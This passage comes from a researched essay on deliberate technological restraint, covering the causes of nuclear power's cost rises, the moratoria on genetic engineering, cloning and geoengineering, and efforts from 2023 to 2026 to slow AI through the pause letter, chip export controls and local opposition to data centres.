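| United States | 4 years at best, for plants begun in the late 1960s | Mostly 10–15 years, for plants begun in the mid-1970s | Rose about ninefold in ten years |
| France | About 6 years in the 1970s | 17 years for Flamanville 3, begun in 2007 | Roughly doubled at most by the 1990s |
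| South Korea | About 5 years in the 1990s | 8–10 years for recent plants | Fell, by the utility's own figures |

South Korea can now build a nuclear plant for $2,000–4,000 per kilowatt, according to a report that Pielke quotes. The Institute for Progress' *Why Does Nuclear Power Plant Construction Cost So Much?* (2023) puts the cost of Vogtle 3, a reactor that opened in Georgia in 2023, at close to $10,000 per kilowatt.

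### How opposition could raise costs

American law gave opponents several chances to intervene. A utility needed one licence to build a reactor and another to run it, and opponents could take part in the hearings for both. From about 1968 they usually did. In 1971 opponents of the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland won a court ruling that required the Atomic Energy Commission, then the regulator, to prepare its own environmental study of each plant, and licensing stopped for 18 months.

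Benson (2022), in *Splitting the Uranium Triangle*, found that construction permit reviews took an average of 14 months before the ruling, 40 months if the ruling came during the review, and 33 months for later applications. Reviews were already getting longer in the late 1960s, so the ruling cannot explain the whole increase. Benson also found that reactors took longer to get an operating licence where state governments intervened more, but warns that the data do not prove the interventions caused the delays.

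In a 1979 study that Benson describes, Cohen found that officials rejected or set aside 89 of 103 substantive objections to nuclear plants. But permits took about 11 months longer when someone objected that a plant might not prevent or contain an accident, and about six months longer when the objection concerned the environmental study. Cohen compared plants that applied in the same year, so the general trend in permit times does not explain these differences. Cohen nevertheless concluded that the regulator's own uncertainty about safety was the main cause of delay, and that attempts to stall by procedural tricks mostly failed.

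If Cohen is right, some of the delay would have happened without protesters, because early designers had overlooked serious hazards. They did not consider earthquakes, for instance, until a utility proposed a reactor at Bodega Bay, near California's San Andreas fault. Regulators would have had to tighten the rules eventually, though protesters probably made them do it sooner.

New rules were especially expensive when they applied to plants already under construction. The number of official guides to acceptable design and construction rose from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978. A new requirement for one pipe might mean removing finished work, redesigning the beams around it and sending other crews away in the meantime. In a 1980 survey, workers at nuclear sites lost 11 hours a week waiting for materials and tools and nearly six hours redoing work. Utilities made this worse by starting construction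 with as little as 10% of the design complete.

Longer construction also meant more interest. Suppose that a plant costs C before interest, that the utility spends this in equal sums at the end of each of T years, and that it borrows at an annual rate i. On completion it owes:

C × ((1 + i)^T − 1) / (iT)

| Interest rate | 5 years to build | 12 years to build |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.11 × C | 1.33 × C |
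| 10% | 1.22 × C | 1.78 × C |

At 10% interest, the extra seven years add 46% to the final bill even if the plant needs no extra construction work. Delays also cost more the later they come. Waiting a year for a construction permit costs a utility little because it has spent hardly anything yet, while waiting a year for permission to run a finished plant adds 10% to everything it owes.

Opponents of the Shoreham plant on Long Island used this second kind of delay. Lanouette reports in *Atomic Energy, 1945-1985* that the plant took 12 years and $4.2 billion to complete. County and state officials then refused to help plan for an evacuation, which held up the full operating licence, and the plant never went into commercial service.

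The longer reviews may have made reactors somewhat safer. Benson found that reactors whose operating licences took 10% longer to review later had about 4% fewer minor safety incidents, after adjusting for age and design.

### What the cost studies found

If protest and regulation made American reactors expensive, costs should have risen less in countries with weaker opposition. Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016), in *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, collected costs for 349 reactors in seven countries, or 58% of all reactors ever built. They used "overnight" costs, which exclude interest during construction. American costs rose much faster than those elsewhere, and South Korean costs fell. They concluded that nuclear technology has no inherent tendency to become more expensive.

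Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, objected to almost every part of this analysis. They argued that overnight costs exclude the expense of slow construction, which is a large part of the cost opponents can impose. They also said that the French figures left out €10 billion of engineering and other costs, and that including those and the full interest raised the cost of France's programme from €73 billion to €106 billion. South Korea's figures, they noted, came from its nuclear utility, and nobody had audited them independently. They also complained that the data were secret, but the Breakthrough Institute's *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors* now offers them for download.

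The strongest evidence that American protesters cannot be the whole explanation is that costs rose nearly everywhere. Of the seven countries, only South Korea saw costs clearly fall after the early years. But a ninefold increase in ten years is much steeper than a doubling in twenty, and something specific to the United States must account for most of that difference. Opposition is one possible cause. Another is that dozens of American utilities ordered many different designs, while a single state-owned company built France's reactors in a few standard series.

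Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020), in *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction*, examined the American increase in more detail. For one common type of plant, they found that 72% of the increase between 1976 and 1987 came from indirect costs, such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings. Changing rules could have caused this, but so could bad management. They therefore studied one structure closely, the containment building, a shell of steel and concrete around the reactor. They attribute its rising cost between 1976 and 2017 to three causes:

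- About 30% came from safety inspections and similar checks that interfered with work on site.
- About 40% came from other declines in productivity, such as crews waiting for tools.
- About 30% came from research and development, mainly a new design with thicker walls.

The Institute for Progress mistakenly applies the first figure to the cost of whole plants. The direct cost of the containment building was only 3–4% of a plant's total, and 80% of the increase came after 1987, long after American utilities had stopped ordering reactors. The effect of safety rules could also be larger than 30%, since the new design was partly meant to improve safety and constant rework damaged morale. A 1980 study attributed a 176% increase in plant costs between the late 1960s and the mid-1970s to regulation. Regulation was clearly a major cause, but the evidence does not support a precise share.

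Opponents might also have kept costs high by preventing the industry from gaining experience. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* argues that this happened from about 1970. Eash-Gates and colleagues cast doubt on this explanation. They found that the first plant was the cheapest in three of the four standard designs that American utilities built most, so repeating a design did not make it cheaper, at least under American conditions. Some builders also did well under the same rules. Florida's St. Lucie 2, under construction during the Three Mile Island accident, took six years and cost a fairly competitive $3,100 per kilowatt.

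### Demand, interest rates and Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Orders for new reactors had already almost stopped, although many accounts date the industry's decline from that day. According to Hultman and Koomey (2013), 40% of American reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before the accident. Costs and construction times were also rising well before 1979.

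Koomey, in *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause*, puts much of the blame on slower growth in demand. American electricity use grew by about 7% a year until the early 1970s and by about 3% a year after the oil shocks. Over a twelve-year planning period, a utility's sales would multiply by 2.25 at the first rate but by 1.43 at the second, so it would need over a third less capacity. Utilities normally kept 15–20% more capacity than peak demand required. By 1975 the margin was 35%, and it stayed at 30% or more until at least 1984.

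The timing suggests that falling electricity demand triggered the collapse in reactor orders. Opponents had been intervening routinely since about 1968 and won the Calvert Cliffs case in 1971, yet orders didn't peak until 1973, and they collapsed when demand did. Opposition probably made the collapse worse by lengthening construction, because a plant that takes twelve years to build is a much bigger gamble on future demand than one that takes five.

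French planners also overestimated demand. In 1973 they expected the country to use 750 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2000, and it used 430. The state utility kept building and ended up with too many reactors, according to Global Chance, a French group critical of nuclear power. The government had announced the programme without a debate in parliament, and French protesters had fewer ways to obstruct it than Americans did. So weak demand did not have to stop construction, although a private American utility that built as France did might have gone bankrupt.

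Interest rates peaked at about 20% around 1980, though high inflation made the real cost of borrowing lower. A 1978 law opened American power generation to independent companies, which could not pass the cost of a failed project on to captive customers. Coal plants also became more expensive, as equipment to clean their smoke added 26% to the cost of building them, according to What Is Nuclear's *Economics of nuclear power*. From the 1990s the main competitor was natural gas, whose plants are cheap and quick to build.

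Three Mile Island mostly hurt plants that were already under construction. In *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, Pielke cites Lovering and colleagues' finding that the median cost of these plants was 2.8 times that of earlier ones. Costs were already climbing, so part of that increase would have happened without the accident. In *The effect of TMI on the electric grid*, Poberejsky argues that the accident itself halted the growth of the American fleet and that a large nuclear programme could have avoided 2.3 million premature deaths from fossil fuels. The first claim is hard to reconcile with the lack of orders before the accident.

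The United States has not completed any reactor begun between 1978 and 2013. Until the late 1980s, spare generating capacity would have ruled out most new plants even without opposition. After that, the effect of opposition depends on what reactors would have cost without it. If they could have been nearly as cheap as South Korean ones, opposition delayed them by more than twenty years, but if gas would still have been cheaper, it hardly delayed them at all. Opposition probably delayed many of the plants begun in the 1970s by a few years. It may also have durably slowed nuclear power nationwide, but the evidence for that is much weaker than the lack of new orders suggests.

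### Germany, Italy and Austria

The effect of opposition is much easier to see where voters or governments rejected nuclear power outright. In November 1978, four months before Three Mile Island, Austrians narrowly voted against starting up their only nuclear plant, which was already complete and has never run. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, after Chernobyl, and their last reactors closed by 1990. A later government tried to return to nuclear power, but 94% of voters rejected its plan in 2011, a few months after the Fukushima accident. Both countries have gone without nuclear power for over thirty-five years, and these are among the best-documented durable national delays of any kind.

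In Germany, a local campaign against a plant at Wyhl in the 1970s grew into a national movement and helped create the Green Party. No plant construction started after 1982. A coalition of Social Democrats and Greens later agreed to phase out the existing plants, but Angela Merkel's government extended their lives in 2010. After Fukushima, Merkel closed eight reactors and set a deadline of 2022 for the rest. The last three shut in April 2023, slightly late because Russia's invasion of Ukraine had cut gas supplies.

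Jeffrey Heninger reviews the cost in AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), one of several case studies of valuable technologies that people chose not to pursue. Heninger cites an estimate by the economists Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha that closing about half of Germany's reactors had these yearly effects:

| Effect | Estimate per year |
|---|---|
| Higher operating costs | $1.6 billion |
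| Damage from extra carbon emissions | $1.8 billion |
| Premature deaths from air pollution | 1,100 |
| Savings from less nuclear waste and accident risk | $0.2 billion |

The net cost is $3.2 billion a year, not counting the deaths. It depends on which plants replaced the reactors and should fall as wind and solar power displace coal.

Heninger estimates that under better regulation, nuclear electricity in the United States could cost $20 less per megawatt-hour than coal power. Switching a fifth of the country's supply, about 800 TWh, from coal to nuclear would then save $16 billion a year. The estimate assumes American builders could match South Korea's costs, which Heninger puts at a quarter of American costs. Heninger is unsure whether activists deliberately used regulation to stop reactors or the regulator had no reason to care whether anyone built them.

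### General purpose or one more source of power?

One argument for calling nuclear power a general-purpose technology is that reactors drive submarines and icebreakers, heat buildings and make isotopes for medicine. The hindsight problem also applies, since a technology that opponents held back had less chance to become general-purpose.

Nearly all civilian reactors only generate electricity. Electric motors led manufacturers to redesign their factories, but a switch from coal to nuclear power requires no change from the customer, because the current is the same. Nuclear power also fails Bekar and colleagues' test that a general-purpose technology has no close substitutes. Cave and colleagues reject that test, but even without it, reactors do poorly on the requirement to become cheaper over time. It seems better to treat nuclear power as one source of electricity, a general-purpose technology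 whose use kept growing in countries that gave up reactors.

Those substitutes made restraint much easier. Nuclear power can compete on cost except where cheap fossil fuels are nearby, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Economics of Nuclear Power*. The United States had plenty of coal and gas, and Germany had coal. France, Japan and South Korea had little fuel of their own, and all three built large fleets. Japan shut down all its reactors after Fukushima but had to import more fuel, and it has since restarted some. Italy is the main exception, because its voters rejected nuclear power even though the country had little coal or oil. It relied on imported gas and on electricity from neighbours such as France, which kept its reactors.

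The decision to limit nuclear power harmed others more than the people who made it. Heninger estimates that in the United States, replacing gas with nuclear power would save almost nothing in direct costs but would prevent about 2,000 deaths a year from air pollution. Replacing coal would prevent about 20,000. Those deaths are scattered and hard to trace to particular power stations, while a power cut would have been obvious to every voter. Opponents of nuclear power never had to defend a policy that left people without electricity. If reactors had been the only way to generate it, the votes in Austria and Italy would probably have gone differently.

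### The revival

By late 2026 nuclear power is more popular with governments than it has been for decades. Reactors generated a record 2,702 TWh in 2025, and national plans add up to 1,457 GW of capacity by 2050 (World Nuclear Association, *Global nuclear electricity generation reaches record high for second year running*, 2026). Reactor restarts in Japan contributed to the record, and operators are building more than 70 GW worldwide (The Deep Dive, *Global Nuclear Power Generation Hits All-Time High in 2025*, 2026). Technology companies are investing in nuclear power for their data centres.

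Actual construction is more modest and mostly in Asia. Work began on eleven reactors in 2025, the most since 2010, but nine were in China and the others in South Korea and Russia. According to RenewEconomy, seven reactors closed permanently that year, and 404 were operating at the start of 2026, down from a peak of 438 in 2002. The world opened 104 reactors and closed 101 over the two decades to 2024, according to pv magazine's *2024 record nuclear power output irrelevant to global energy landscape* (2025). China opened 51 and closed none, so the rest of the world closed almost twice as many as it opened.

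Policy has changed faster than the number of reactors. Belgium repealed its phase-out law in May 2025 but still closed three old reactors that year. Taiwan shut its last reactor in May 2025. That same month, the US president ordered the nuclear regulator to set clearer limits on design changes during construction. Congress has not made those limits law, so a later president could drop them. The AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025) opposes loosening nuclear rules to power AI and warns that doing so could lead governments to tolerate more exposure to radiation.

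The undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island ran for decades after the accident at the neighbouring reactor, then closed in 2019 because it could not compete with cheap gas. In 2024 its owner agreed to restart it to supply Microsoft. Safety rules had changed little in those five years, but a large customer was now willing to pay for steady power. This supports Koomey's emphasis on demand, but only partly, because restarting a reactor avoids most of the construction costs that opponents helped to raise.

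In official policy, the delay is ending in several countries, but new electricity will take years longer, since a large American reactor ordered in 2026 would be unlikely to open before the mid-2030s. Reaching 1,457 GW by 2050 would require adding about 45 GW a year even if no reactor closed, and the projects begun in 2025 total only 12 GW.

Countries that stopped building reactors also lost suppliers and experienced crews. At Vogtle and an abandoned project in South Carolina, workers placed concrete eight to thirteen times more slowly than industry guidelines assumed. A long pause can therefore keep a technology expensive after most of the opposition has gone. South Korea and China kept building and now have a large advantage.

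## Moratoria on genetic engineering, cloning and geoengineering

Opponents of nuclear power mostly fought a technology that utilities were already building. Resistance to genetic engineering and geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate) often started at an earlier stage, sometimes among the scientists doing the work. Several of the resulting halts have held for decades, but most cover only one use of a technology.

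### The recombinant DNA pause

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms. In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, planned to put genes from a tumour virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. A virologist warned that the bacteria might spread cancer genes, and Mertz gave up the experiment, as Yi (2025) recounts in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*.

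By 1973 researchers could copy one species' genes inside another. On 26 July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to pause experiments that gave bacteria new antibiotic resistance or toxins, or that joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that multiplies in bacteria. No law required the pause, but Berg recalls in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA* (2004) that everyone observed it.

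The pause lasted seven months, until about 150 scientists met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. They agreed that most of the work could go ahead if the safety measures matched the estimated risk. In the *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, they put off only a few experiments, such as those using DNA from highly dangerous germs.

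In July 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of this research in the United States, turned the advice into detailed guidelines. The riskiest permitted work required airlocks and showers. Some experiments had to use a weakened strain of *E. coli*, of which only about one bacterium in 100 million could survive outside the laboratory. Congress never made the guidelines law, but the NIH could withdraw a laboratory's funding, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

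Commercial work hardly slowed. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic method in November 1974, during the pause, and one of the inventors co-founded Genentech in April 1976. Early in 1977, scientists in San Francisco who were racing to clone the insulin gene used carrier DNA that the NIH had not yet certified. Yi reports that they kept working with the results for weeks after discovering the breach, though they eventually destroyed them. The pause delayed the experiments it covered by seven months, and the guidelines may have delayed the riskiest ones by another year or two. Within a few years biologists had concluded that the dangers were small.

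Berg thought the pause worked because the scientists raised the alarm themselves and settled the matter before a permanent opposition could form. He doubted that a similar meeting could settle disputes over modified crops or human embryos, which involve commercial interests and deeply held values.

### Genetically modified crops in Europe

American farmers began planting genetically modified crops on a large scale in 1996. The European Union stopped approving new ones in October 1998. The following June, Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block approvals until the EU had stricter rules (ASIL's *Biotech Products WTO Panel Report*). The EU never formally adopted a moratorium and denied that one existed. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization, whose panel ruled in 2006 that there had been a moratorium and that it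 had caused "undue delay" (USTR's *Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products*). By then the EU had resumed approvals, starting with an imported sweetcorn in May 2004.

The halt lasted about five and a half years, but European farmers have grown few GM crops since. They still grow only one commercially, an insect-resistant maize that the EU approved in 1998, just before the halt, and most of it is in Spain. Since 2015 member states have been able to ban cultivation on their own territory, and more than half have done so. Elsewhere, farmers plant about 200 million hectares of GM crops, roughly the area of Mexico.

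This delay has been durable, we can identify the opponents and the action that worked, and there is a good comparison across the Atlantic. Resistance doesn't explain the whole gap, because Europe grows relatively little soya and cotton, two of the main GM crops. Shoppers also avoided GM food and supermarkets stopped stocking it, though campaigners had helped to shape shoppers' preferences. European farmers missed out on some savings on pesticides and labour. American industry groups estimated their own lost exports at $300 million a year, according to CORDIS, the EU's research news service. Europe still imports large amounts of GM soya to feed its livestock.

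The EU has begun to relax its rules for gene-edited plants. Gene editing can change a plant's own DNA without adding genes from an unrelated species, but in 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that such plants fell under the GM law of 2001. On 17 June 2026 the EU adopted a regulation that exempts edited plants from that law if they are equivalent to conventionally bred ones. Other edited plants stay under the GM rules. The regulation applies only from 17 July 2028, ten years after the court's ruling, and until then the old rules cover every edited plant, according to the European Commission. Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti point out in *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* that there is still no similar route for edited farm animals or microbes.

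### Golden rice

Golden rice contains beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. A lack of vitamin A blinds and kills many young children in poor countries. European scientists announced the rice in 2000, and the Philippines permitted commercial growing in July 2021.

Technical problems caused much of that 21-year wait. The first version contained too little beta-carotene, and breeders later abandoned an improved line because it yielded poorly. In 2013, opponents destroyed a field trial in the Philippines. GRAIN, a group that campaigns against GM crops, says more than 400 people took part. But trials continued at other sites, so the attack can explain only a small part of the wait.

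The courts have had a clearer effect. In April 2024 the Philippine Court of Appeals revoked the permits for golden rice and an insect-resistant eggplant, in a case brought by Greenpeace and a Philippine farmers' group. The court cited a lack of "full scientific certainty" about the crops' effects, according to the Inquirer. The rice's developer appealed, and the Supreme Court was still reviewing the case in December 2025 (Manila Bulletin (2025)). The delay is easier to measure for the eggplant than for the rice, because farmers in Bangladesh have grown a similar eggplant since 2014. Philippine courts had already halted the eggplant's field trials in 2013, so lawsuits probably account for much of the gap of more than ten years between the two countries.

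### Cloning and gene-edited babies

In 1997, Scottish scientists announced Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. Most countries soon banned or condemned cloning to produce a human baby. The United States has no federal ban, only state laws and limits on funding, yet nobody has shown that a cloned child has been born there or anywhere else. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, attributes this simply to very low demand. Infertile couples can usually turn to IVF or donors, and few people want a genetic copy of themselves.

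Cloning was also dangerous. Dolly was the only lamb from 277 attempts, and scientists did not clone a monkey by the same method until 2017. Few people would have used cloning even if it had been legal, so the bans may not have delayed anything so far.

Heritable gene editing makes changes to an embryo's DNA that its descendants can inherit. It became practical after 2012, when scientists described CRISPR, a cheap and precise editing tool. *Trust in Science* notes that biologists responded much as they had in the 1970s, by publishing a call for restraint and then holding a conference. In 2015 Congress barred the American drug regulator from considering trials. Chinese guidelines also forbade the practice but set no clear criminal penalty.

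In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to resist HIV. A third such child was born in 2019. His team had forged ethics documents, and several foreign scientists had known of the plan without stopping it. A court sentenced him to three years in prison, and China then made implanting edited embryos a crime. Existing norms and guidelines had not prevented the births, which required little more than a fertility clinic and a few willing couples, and officials stepped in only after the work became public.

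No further births of gene-edited babies had come to light by the end of 2025. Fear of prison may be one reason, but most couples also have little to gain. Those at risk of passing on a genetic disease can usually have their embryos screened instead. The twins' parents did not need the edit to protect their daughters from their father's HIV, because clinics could already remove the virus from sperm. Demand could grow if editing became safe enough to improve healthy embryos, and in 2025 several American start-ups announced plans to research embryo editing.

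### Solar geoengineering

The most widely discussed form of solar geoengineering would put fine particles into the stratosphere to reflect sunlight. AI Impacts estimates that it would cost $1–10 billion a year and bring global benefits of $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century. The benefit estimate assumes that side effects, such as changes in rainfall, would be small, an assumption scientists have not tested outdoors.

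For decades climate scientists avoided geoengineering, publishing one or two papers on it a year. Paul Crutzen, a Nobel prizewinner, broke the taboo with an essay in 2006, and by 2009 there were more than 50 papers a year. Outdoor experiments still met strong opposition. In 2011 a British funding body postponed a plan to spray water from a tethered balloon, and the researchers cancelled it the next year, partly because of a patent dispute.

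Harvard's project, SCoPEx, would have released up to about two kilograms of mineral dust 20 km up. The team first planned to fly the equipment over northern Sweden in 2021 without releasing anything. The Saami Council, which represents the region's indigenous people, objected along with environmental groups, and the project's advisory committee recommended a halt. Harvard ended the project in March 2024.

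Resistance clearly stopped the Harvard experiment, but it has probably not delayed the use of geoengineering yet. In *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, AI Impacts finds it unsurprising that nobody has deployed the particles, because they would work within months or years and warming is not yet very costly. So far, researchers have lost about fifteen years of outdoor evidence, and opponents can cite that gap as a reason not to go ahead.

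The halt looks weaker in 2026 than when Harvard abandoned its experiment. ARIA, a British government research agency, is spending about £57 million over several years on climate cooling, including small outdoor experiments, although its stratospheric test would expose mineral samples on a balloon and bring them back. Private companies have gone further. Make Sunsets, an American start-up, has released sulphur dioxide from balloons since 2022, in amounts far too small to affect the climate. Stardust, an Israeli-American company, raised $60 million in 2025 to develop reflective particles. University committees and public funders, which stopped the earlier experiments, have no power over these firms, but some governments do. Mexico announced a ban in 2023 after Make Sunsets launched balloons there, and Tennessee and Florida have since passed bans.

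### Two collections of cases

AI Impacts and the legal scholar Matthijs Maas have both collected cases of restraint, partly to judge whether people could hold back advanced AI. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* defines these cases fairly strictly, as ones where someone could have expected substantial value from a technology but passed it up because of harms that would not fall directly on them.

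The project has investigated geoengineering, nuclear power and human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. It estimates that challenge trials could have brought Covid vaccines forward by more than a month. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* puts the loss from forgoing them at $1–10 trillion and 100,000 to a million lives. Ethics boards do allow some challenge trials, and researchers ran at least 60 between 1970 and 2018.

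AI Impacts concludes that social norms can hold back even very valuable technologies, especially when regulators enforce them, and that scientists have the most influence while a field is young. Regulators also have reason to be cautious, because the public blames them for approving something harmful but rarely for blocking something useful.

The project's main doubt about its own cases is whether anyone could have captured the value. It estimates that a large country would gain a net of around $10 billion a year from geoengineering, 1% or less of the estimated global benefit. A government that gives this up to avoid a diplomatic crisis has resisted a much smaller incentive than the global benefit of trillions suggests. Similarly, vaccine makers would have earned little extra by selling the same doses two months sooner.

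Maas has a longer and looser list of about 160 candidate cases, many of which he says need much more analysis. In *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay for Verfassungsblog, he describes nuclear-powered aircraft, a Soviet forerunner of the internet, a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, and dozens of nuclear weapons programmes that states considered or began and mostly abandoned. He argues that people underestimate restraint because unbuilt technologies leave few traces and historians tend to assume that an abandoned project could never have worked.

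The obvious objection is that many of these projects were unprofitable or unworkable. A nuclear-powered aircraft needed heavy shielding to protect its crew, and long-range missiles soon did its job better. Poor batteries are a much simpler explanation for why early electric cars lost to petrol cars than Maas's suggestion that buyers saw petrol as more masculine. In some of his other examples, such as the late invention of the flying shuttle, nobody decided to hold back.

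Maas concedes that cost and doubts about feasibility explain some cases, and says that treaties, public pressure or concern about risk were decisive in only a few. The 160 cases are therefore leads to investigate, and nobody knows how many would still count after a proper comparison with what would have happened otherwise.

### What the lasting halts have in common

In each of the longer halts, most people had an acceptable alternative.

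| Halt | Length by late 2026 | Main alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Two kinds of recombinant DNA experiment | 7 months | Other experiments |
| Most GM crops on European farms | 28 years | Conventional seed, imported GM feed |
| Human reproductive cloning | 29 years since Dolly's announcement | IVF, donors |
| Heritable gene editing | 11 years since the 2015 conference, with one known breach | Embryo screening |
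| Outdoor tests of stratospheric particles | 15 years, apart from small releases | Computer models, cutting emissions |

Sandberg suggests that bans tend to work when a technology needs large and visible equipment, when few people want it, or when one body can decide and enforce. Europe's restrictions on genetically modified crops fit this pattern well, since fields are hard to hide, shoppers were unenthusiastic and new crops needed EU approval. Heritable genome editing needs no large equipment, so the ban on it relies more on weak demand. Withholding funding works only if there is no other source. In 1996 Congress stopped federal funding for research that destroys human embryos, but private donors and several states paid for stem-cell work instead.

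Of these technologies, only recombinant DNA has a good claim to be general-purpose, or at least the core of a general-purpose technology. By 2004, Berg could cite its use in biology, medicine, agriculture and forensics, and it made many later inventions possible. It was also halted for the shortest time. The longer halts each cover a single application, and the underlying methods kept spreading. For example, Europeans who would not eat GM maize took insulin made by GM bacteria, and regulators approved a CRISPR treatment for sickle-cell disease in 2023 while heritable editing remained off limits.

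The comparison depends partly on hindsight. If Asilomar had led to a lasting ban on all recombinant DNA work, the technique might now be an obscure entry on Maas's list.

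## Attempts to slow AI, 2023 to 2026, and the delay they bought

Since 2022, people have tried to slow AI with petitions, export laws, planning refusals, union contracts and school rules. In 2026 a leading AI company postponed one of its own models. These efforts differ in what they could delay, whether one company, one country, some group of users, or the most advanced AI anywhere.

### The 2023 pause letter

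On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released its model GPT-4, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute published an open letter. The signatories asked every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs refused. The signatories included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the entrepreneur Elon Musk.

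No major lab agreed. In May Google announced a new model, PaLM 2, and said it was already training a successor. In July Anthropic released Claude 2, and Musk announced his own AI company. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April that the company was not yet training GPT-5, but did not present this as a response to the letter.

No lab released a model clearly better than GPT-4 during those six months, but this does not show that the labs complied. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 in 2022, and its competitors needed more time to catch up. The letter probably caused no delay, though nobody has published an estimate.

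The biologists who paused recombinant DNA work in 1974 were pausing their own experiments, but few of the 2023 signatories could stop a training run. The signatories also had less to offer a lab that did stop. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that a pause "made little sense back then" because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. Amodei ran one of the labs that declined to pause, so he is partly defending that decision.

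### Chip export controls

In October 2022 the United States barred sales of the most advanced AI chips to China. Unlike most opponents of technology in earlier centuries, American officials wanted the technology to advance quickly at home and slowly in a rival country.

The controls had gaps from the start. Nvidia, the main chip designer, made slightly weaker chips that met the rules, and sold them in China until the US government tightened the limits a year later. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 2,000 of these chips to train a model that surprised American competitors. Smugglers brought in others, between 10,000 and several hundred thousand in 2024 by one estimate. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China a considerably better chip.

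CNAS, a Washington think tank on security policy, made an early forecast of the size of the setback. It estimated that the cost of training a model of any given ability would fall about 1,000-fold in five years, and that developers using older chips could be at a roughly tenfold disadvantage by 2027. A thousandfold fall in five years is tenfold every 20 months, so if the disadvantage is one of cost, a Chinese company with the same budget could train a given model about 20 months after an American one.

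The actual gap seems to be smaller. Amodei wrote in November 2026 that American companies were rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Chinese developers can also narrow the gap by distillation, or training a model on a better model's outputs. Anthropic argues that Chinese companies will catch up unless the government closes the loopholes and stops distillation, both of which would benefit Anthropic commercially. Amodei also supports three bills to tighten the chip controls, according to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

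Chinese developers were already behind in 2022, so the controls may explain only part of the 6-to-12-month gap. But without the controls they might have overtaken the Americans by now, in which case the delay is longer than the gap. The controls probably delayed China by some months, but no estimate separates their effect from everything else that changed. There is no sign that they slowed the most advanced AI anywhere, and they may have helped American companies get scarce chips that Chinese buyers wanted.

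### Opposition to data centres

Residents have fought data centres, the buildings that house AI chips, over electricity bills, water, noise and farmland. Few of these campaigns were about AI itself. Data Center Watch, which tracks local opposition in the United States, counted $18 billion of blocked projects and $46 billion of delayed ones up to March 2025. In the following three months, it counted another $98 billion of blocked or delayed projects.

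These totals overstate the lost capacity, because developers often try again nearby. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously rejected a large project that needed the city's water. The developer redesigned the cooling system to use far less water and continued the project outside the city limits. Microsoft dropped a site in Caledonia, Wisconsin, that October and began looking for another in the same region. St. Charles, Missouri, adopted a one-year moratorium in 2025, and a number of American towns and counties have passed similar ones, but these moratoriums, like guild bans, apply only within the jurisdiction that adopts them.

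Nobody has estimated the effect of this opposition on total computing capacity. A rough calculation gives a sense of scale. Suppose that capacity doubles every year, and that opponents permanently remove 5% of what companies would otherwise have had. Companies then reach any given capacity later by

log₂(1 / 0.95) ≈ 0.074 years

or about 27 days. Even that assumes the chips meant for a blocked site sit unused. If chips or power equipment are scarcer than sites, companies will install them somewhere else and the delay will be smaller.

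Opponents would have a much larger effect if they slowed the *growth* of computing capacity. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) sets out a model of this. An AI system's ability depends on A × C, where C is the computing power used to train it and A measures how efficiently its algorithms use that power. Algorithms improve through experiments, which need computing power of their own, E:

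dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

A positive β means that improvements get harder to find. The growth rate of A is then proportional to E^λ / A^β. It stays constant only if the top and bottom of that fraction grow equally fast, which requires A to grow at λ/β times the rate of E. So if C and E both grow at a rate g, then A × C grows at

g × (1 + λ/β)

Halving the growth of computing power therefore halves the growth of A × C, once algorithms have had time to adjust. A milestone four years away could then be nearly eight years away. Local opposition has not come close to causing such a slowdown. The equation also leaves out research done by AI systems, which could keep algorithms improving even if computing power grew slowly.

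### Limits on the use of AI

The clearest measurement of how long a restriction delayed people's use of AI comes from Italy. At the end of March 2023, its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country for about four weeks. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared programmers in Italy with those in other European countries. Italian programmers' output fell by around half in the first two working days and then recovered, while Italians used tools to get around internet blocks more often. Many people who wanted ChatGPT therefore seem to have lost it for only a few days.

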